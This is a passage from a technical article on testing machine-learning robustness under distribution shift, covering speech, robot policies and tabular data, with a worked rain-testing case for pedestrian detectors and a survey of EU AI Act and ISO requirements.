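| Korean | 6.8 | 121.0 |

A developer who tested only read speech would have thought the perturbation was mild. The averages above 100 mean that some systems inserted many words that nobody said, and one or two systems may account for much of the increase. The benchmark's recordings are not especially hard for people, who had an average error rate of 4.7%.

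The ranking of the systems also changed between languages. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error rate of the seven systems on Chinese with regional accents (7.5%, compared with 37.9% for the next best) but the highest on English with foreign accents (6.8%). Tay and colleagues think its training data probably covered Chinese more broadly.

Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on real recordings of children speaking English and 3.7% on artificial child voices reading the same words. The artificial voices copied the pitch of children's speech but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. Generated weather was likewise easier than real weather for an image classifier.

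### Robots and moved cameras

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests policies for a simulated robot arm by changing one of seven factors at a time. *DIVA* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants, with 1,076 to 1,601 per factor. Policies learn only from demonstrations without these changes, then attempt each variant once. With that many attempts per factor, the standard error of each factor's success rate from chance alone is at most about 1.5 percentage points.

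Several papers have since used the same test. The following table combines success rates, in percent, for two versions of the OpenVLA-OFT policy from *LIBERO-Plus*, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), w²VLA from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Policy | Image degradation | Lighting | Background | Object layout | Robot's starting position | Camera position |
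|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 56.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 49.9 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 69.9 | 38.6 | 10.4 |
| MCF-Proto | 84.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| w²VLA | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.5 | – | – | 9.8 |
| ΔWAM | – | 86.8 | 94.1 | 58.4 | 96.2 | 60.9 |

w²VLA scores 4 points higher than MCF-Proto when images are degraded, but 60 points lower when the camera is moved. Degraded images lower w²VLA's success rate by half a point from 88.6% under ordinary conditions, while camera changes lower it by nearly 79 points.

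*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* explains that moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position alters which movement is correct for a given image. A cup in the middle of the picture may call for a reach straight ahead with one camera position and a reach to the left with another. Noise and lighting change how the cup looks but not which reach is correct. Image noise is the simplest perturbation to borrow from another field, but it is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will work after its camera is bumped.

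An overall score can hide these differences. OpenVLA-OFT averages 71.4% over the seven factors and w²VLA about 69.5%, but if the tester leaves out camera changes because the camera is bolted in place, w²VLA leads by about 80% to 74%.

Published totals also need checking. *ΔWAM* reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, 2.1 points above the best competitor, and a rate of 91.2% when the instruction is reworded. But even if its policy never failed on degraded images, the seven factors would average at most 84%, whether weighted equally or by the number of variants in *DIVA*. Either at least one of the published figures is wrong, or the paper counted the variants differently.

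### When one error changes the next input

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph will receive the same next photograph anyway. A robot that moves its hand too far to the left will see a different next image. If $\pi$ is the policy and $s_t$ describes where the arm and the objects are at step $t$, then

$$a_t=\pi(x_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=C(s_{t+1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the movement, $F$ stands for the physics and $C$ for the camera. The policy's own movements therefore help determine its later inputs.

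A robot policy learns from demonstrations in which the arm stays close to a good path. Once the arm leaves that path, the images look less like the demonstrations, and another error becomes more likely. Even if the risk were the same at every step, it would add up. A robot with a 0.1% chance of ruining the task at each of 100 steps succeeds in about 90% of attempts, while one with a 1% chance succeeds in about 37%. A tester who adds noise to recorded images and checks each movement separately might consider a 1% error rate harmless.

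The robot can also correct its errors. Suppose its hand is $e_t$ millimeters from the target, the policy misjudges this distance by $n_t$, and each movement removes a tenth of the distance that the policy estimates:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-0.1\,(e_t+n_t).$$

If $n_t$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters, the hand's final error has a standard deviation of only 2.3 millimeters, because the misjudgments largely cancel. If a moved camera shifts every estimate by 10 millimeters in the same direction, the hand settles 10 millimeters from the target. The two kinds of error are similar in size in a single image but affect the task differently. Real policies are more complicated, but the example shows why testers need to run the policy and not just replay old images.

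A simulator does this, but *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) notes that building an accurate one for a new environment can take months. The paper instead tries to predict how a policy will perform in changed conditions while running it only in ordinary ones. It uses an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs, with a statistical guarantee on how often it raises false alarms. This method never receives the images that would follow from the policy's errors in the changed conditions, so its predictions need to be checked in hardware trials. The LIBERO-Plus scores come entirely from simulation, so they don't show how often a real arm would fail after someone moved its camera.

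### The same loan record with a different risk

Gaussian noise is a poor fit for tabular records because their columns depend on each other. Suppose a loan application lists an income of \$40,000, debts of \$10,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. If a tester adds independent noise to all three numbers, the ratio will almost certainly no longer equal the debts divided by the income. The tester can avoid this by adding noise only to the income and debts and then recomputing the ratio.

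Copied labels are a harder problem. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records and 100 of them default. After the economy turns, 200 of another 1,000 applicants with the same record default. A model that predicted a 10% risk for the first group still predicts 10% for the second, because its inputs haven't changed. If the lender earns \$1,000 on each repaid loan and loses \$8,000 on each default, the average loan to these applicants goes from a \$100 profit to an \$800 loss. A model that approves them is therefore now worse than one that rejects them, although it used to be better.

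Noise with copied labels cannot reproduce this change. In the notation introduced earlier, the default rate among altered records that end up as $x'$ is

$$Q(\text{default}\mid x')=\int w(x\mid x')\,P(\text{default}\mid x)\,dx,\qquad w(x\mid x')=\frac{K(x'\mid x)\,P(x)}{\int K(x'\mid u)\,P(u)\,du}.$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1, so the new rate is a weighted average of the old rates for the records that the noise could turn into $x'$. If those rates all lie between 5% and 15%, so does the new rate. Stronger noise could mix in applicants with higher risks, but the overall default rate in the test data would stay the same because the noise doesn't change any outcomes.

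To simulate the change, the tester has to leave the records unchanged and alter the labels. If the tester relabels a random ninth of the 900 applicants who repaid as defaulters, 200 of the 1,000 applicants will be labeled as defaulters. The tester needs a basis for choosing 20%, such as default rates from an earlier recession. The new rate may also differ between types of applicant. A construction worker's risk may rise much more than that of a hospital worker with the same income.

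Statistical tests can help identify which kind of change has occurred. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents a method that tests separately for changes in the inputs, in the labels, in the inputs for a given label and in the labels for given inputs. Detecting the last kind requires labels from the new period, and a lender, for example, may have to wait months or years to learn who has defaulted.

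Researchers have studied distribution shifts less in tabular data than in images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that shifts in tabular data had received little attention, even though lenders and doctors rely on such data for important decisions. Some tabular datasets also lack the clear relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data that is usual for images.

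The correct answer for the same input can change in other fields too. Tay and colleagues note that conventions differ on whether a transcript should include filler words. If a speech system moves from a customer who wants "um" left out to one who wants it kept, the correct transcripts change even if the recordings stay the same, so adding noise to the recordings would not test for this shift.

### Findings by field

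The final table compares six findings or assumptions from image research with results in other fields. "Replicated" means that at least one study in the field found the same thing, and "untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far establishes whether the finding or assumption holds there.

| Finding or assumption from images | Text | Speech | Robotics | Tabular records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
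| Robustness to one perturbation often doesn't extend to another | Replicated | Replicated | Replicated | Replicated |
| A simulation that leaves out a real effect can mislead | Untested | Replicated: missing echoes favored MVDR | Replicated: some drone faults occurred only in simulation | Replicated: ignoring a change in population favored the wrong repair |
| Generated inputs can be easier than real ones | Replicated: simulated typos were usually milder than real ones | Replicated: artificial child voices | Untested | Untested |
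| Models that resist random noise usually resist worst-case perturbations | Untested | Contradicted in one comparison of nine systems | Untested | Untested |
| More accurate models usually stay more accurate after a shift | Untested | Replicated overall, but a poor guide among the best systems | Untested | Contradicted in some datasets |
| Old labels remain usable after the shift | Replicated for light typing errors, contradicted for some rewritten questions | Replicated for noise and echoes, contradicted if transcription rules change | Contradicted once the robot leaves the recorded path | Replicated for failed joins, contradicted when risks change |

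## How can a tester check and justify the choice?

Before running the test, a tester can write down why it includes each perturbation and which expected changes it leaves out. A small set of labeled data from the new setting then helps show whether the choice was good. In the invented case below, a company's vehicles use a camera to detect pedestrians in a dry city, and the company wants to run them in a city where it often rains at night.

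### From incident reports to perturbations

The company must decide whether to allow driving on rainy nights and whether to use version A, the current detector, or version B, which its developers trained with simulated rain. It will allow the driving only if the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 meters in at least 80% of images (other sensors and a human driver provide backup). It sets this limit in advance so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The first decision depends on an accuracy estimate and the second on a ranking of the two versions.

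The tester then reads the vehicle logs and 40 reports of pedestrians missed on rainy nights in the old city, and looks for a perturbation to match each cause of the misses.

| Main cause | Reports | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little light | 12 | Darken well-lit raw images and add the noise measured for this camera |
| Drops on the glass | 9 | Blur and bend small patches of the image |
| Rain in the air | 4 | Add streaks and reduce contrast with distance |
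| Spray from other vehicles | 3 | Cover the lower part of the image with a white veil |
| Glare from the wet road | 7 | None |
| Umbrellas and hoods | 5 | None |

The perturbations cover 28 of the 40 reports. The tester records the other two causes, glare and umbrellas, as gaps because a good score wouldn't show how the system handles them. The counts are only a rough guide to the new city. They include only failures that somebody noticed, and people in a dry city rarely carry umbrellas.

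### Severities and controls

The tester uses weather records for the planned hours of service to find how often each combination of light level and rain rate occurs. To convert a rain rate into a number of drops, the tester photographs the windshield of a parked vehicle at known rain rates. Each of 1,000 labeled evening images from the old city is then assigned one combination drawn from the records, so the average score weights each severity by how often it occurs in them.

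Two people who don't know the labels look at a sample of the altered images. If neither can find the pedestrian, a camera-based detector probably can't either. The tester reports these images separately but doesn't delete them, since the pedestrian would still be in the road. Such images are a reason to restrict driving in those conditions.

The test has two controls. In the first, the tester runs the unaltered images twice to see how much the results vary on their own. In the second, the tester sends the images through the whole perturbation program with every severity set to zero. This would reveal side effects such as the file compression in ImageNet-C's published images.

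Finally, the tester withholds the spray perturbation from the developers. They used the other three to train version B, so its scores on those may not reflect how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The results below are percentages of images.

| Test images | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (same in both runs) | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| All severities at zero | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Low light | 87.0 | 89.0 |
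| Drops on the glass | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Rain in the air | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Low light, drops and rain together | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Spray (kept out of development) | 80.0 | 81.0 |

The combined test was necessary because the separate tests underestimated the loss of accuracy. For version A, the separate drops from the zero-severity control add up to 9.5 points, which would leave accuracy at 82%, but the combination lowers it to 78%.

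Version B leads by 8 points on the combination it was trained for and by only 1 point on spray, so much of its advantage may be specific to the simulated rain. Still, its 86% is above the limit. If the company relied on the synthetic test alone, it would choose version B and allow driving on rainy nights.

### What 200 labeled images can show

Before deciding, the company collects 200 labeled images on rainy nights in the new city, each from a different trip. Version B is right on 146 of them, or 73%. If the images are independent, the standard error is

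$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times0.27}{200}}=0.031,$$

and the 95% interval is $0.73\pm1.96\times0.031$, or 67% to 79%. The whole interval is below 80%, so version B does not meet the limit.

The same images do not show which version is better. Version A is right on 140 of the 200 images, or 70%. The two versions differ on 30 images, with B right on 18 and A on 12, so B leads by 3 points. The standard error of this lead is $\sqrt{30-6^2/200}/200$, or 2.7 points, which gives an interval from about −2 to 8 points. This interval includes both no improvement and the 8-point improvement in the synthetic test.

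These calculations would understate the uncertainty if the company had taken 20 images on each of ten nights. Images from the same night share the same weather and often the same streets. If results from the same night had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times as large, by the formula given earlier for correlated noise. The 200 images would then provide only as much information as about 69 independent ones. The interval would widen to 63–83%, and the company could no longer rule out that version B meets the limit.

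A larger sample would give a narrower interval. The company would need about 1,500 independent images to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 2 points.

### When synthetic and real results disagree

Version B is 13 points less accurate on the real images than on the synthetic ones. The interval for this gap, which accounts for sampling error in both sets, is 6.5 to 19.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The tester should then check that both sets use the same labeling rules and contain pedestrians at similar distances.

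The gap may also have little to do with rain. To check, the company labels another 200 images from dry nights in the new city. Version B is right on 83% of them, compared with 91% of the old city's images, so 8 of the gap's 13 points appear even in dry weather. Accuracy falls another 10 points from dry to rainy nights in the new city, compared with 4.5 in the simulation. The interval for the real loss is 2 to 18 points, which includes 4.5, so the simulated rain may be about right.

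Looking through the failures can suggest what else is missing. Suppose 20 of the rainy images show someone with an umbrella or hood, and version B fails on 14 of them. On the other 180 images it is right 78% of the time, 5 points below its accuracy on dry nights. This is close to the predicted loss, which suggests that umbrellas and hoods account for much of the remaining difference. The tester had recorded them as a gap at the start, but found this pattern after looking at the failures and might have noticed many others, so it needs checking on new images. The company could photograph people with umbrellas on a test track.

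If the tester made the simulated rain heavier until version B scored 73%, the test would match the real result only because the excess rain made up for the effects of umbrellas and unfamiliar streets. It would also exaggerate the benefit of better windshield wipers. A revised perturbation model needs a new labeled sample, because the tester will have used the old one to make the revision.

The company should rely on the real images and not allow driving on rainy nights yet. If the real result had been better than the synthetic one, the company should have been slower to dismiss the synthetic failures, because the real images might not have included heavy rain. If heavy rain falls on one rainy night in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen rainy nights include no heavy rain. The tester should therefore compare real and synthetic results at the same severity, and check whether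 the strongest settings are realistic.

### How many models it takes to check a ranking

The company may also want to know whether its test can predict which detectors will lose the most accuracy in the new city. Two versions are too few to tell. Suppose it tests 18 detectors and finds a correlation of 0.6 between their predicted and real drops. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation $r$ into a number $z$ whose sampling error is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$:

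$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=\frac12\ln\frac{1.6}{0.4}=0.693,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{18-3}}=0.258.$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is $0.693\pm1.96\times0.258$, or 0.187 to 1.199. Converting both ends back with $r=(e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives a correlation between 0.18 and 0.83, so the test could be almost useless for predicting the drops or very good for it.

Even this wide interval assumes that the 18 detectors are independent. If they were six designs, each trained three times with nearly identical results, they would provide little more information than six detectors, and with $n=6$ the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.95. The 18 X-ray classifiers of Stammel and colleagues had a similar problem.

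With more labeled images, a tester could measure each detector's drop more precisely, but that would not make up for having few detectors. Narrowing the interval to 0.49–0.69 would take about 160 independent detectors. Few companies have that many, so the tester will usually have to report that the ranking is uncertain.

### What official texts require

Official texts call for robustness but leave most of these choices to developers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. In the instructions for use, developers must also declare the accuracy level and how they measured it. The article mentions adversarial examples as a security threat but doesn't specify a noise type,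 severity or perturbation distribution.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates for Article 15. The article applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. It does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector on either date, because the Act mostly leaves vehicles to their own legislation. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires lawmakers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they adopt detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

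*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. A European standard could make them more specific, and the Commission has requested one on robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. But the German standards institute, DIN, gives August 4, 2026 as the start date for the robustness part in its project entry *AI trustworthiness framework*.

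Until such a standard exists, a developer could satisfy a checklist with a weak test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist has a yes-or-no item on whether the developer has completed robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions". A developer who had added only Gaussian noise to some images might answer yes.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which are used to try to prove that a network's output stays the same for every input within stated limits. The standard requires developers to define the domain in which the network will operate through clear attributes, and recommends setting bounds on them (ISO/IEC, 2023). For example, a network should still recognize a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A draft of the standard required a stability criterion to specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability expected (ISO/IEC,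 2022). The developer thus chooses the limits but does not need to choose a perturbation distribution, because the proof covers every permitted input, however rare.

A companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is closer to the rain test. Its December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) calls for developers to describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected perturbations and to justify that description. They must also justify their pass marks, test perturbations separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations. Gaussian and uniform noise appear only as examples. The draft recommends deriving perturbations from the intended domain, then adding ones found in field data. The rain test would meet several of these requirements, but the draft also calls for regular testing on representative data after deployment. ISO lists the standard as a final draft awaiting formal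 approval.

For vehicles, ISO (2022) describes ISO 21448 as a general argument framework and guidance. The standard concerns hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or specification falls short, as when a camera performs poorly in rain. Its clauses cover acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and the identification of triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says developers must show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Neither the scope nor the clause headings of ISO 21448 name a perturbation distribution, so the company would have to justify its own choice of rain distribution.

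### What a test report should disclose

Because developers make these choices, readers need enough detail to judge them. A report on the rain test should include:

- **The decision and its limit.** Readers should know that the company set 80% before testing, and why.
- **All the causes considered.** The list should include glare and umbrellas, with a note that the test has no perturbation for them.
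- **The exact perturbations.** Someone else should be able to repeat the test from the code, settings, random seeds and file format. If the company used a learned generator, the report should also describe its training data and any checks for unwanted changes.
- **The source of the severities.** A reader with different weather records needs the accuracy at each severity to recalculate the average.
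- **What the developers had seen.** The report should state which perturbations they used for training or tuning and which they did not.
- **Every result.** This means the controls, the separate and combined perturbations, and the real images, with sample sizes and intervals. It should also show how many trips, nights or independent models the data came from.
- **Later changes.** If the tester revised the rain after seeing the real images, the report should give both versions and say which images tested the new one.
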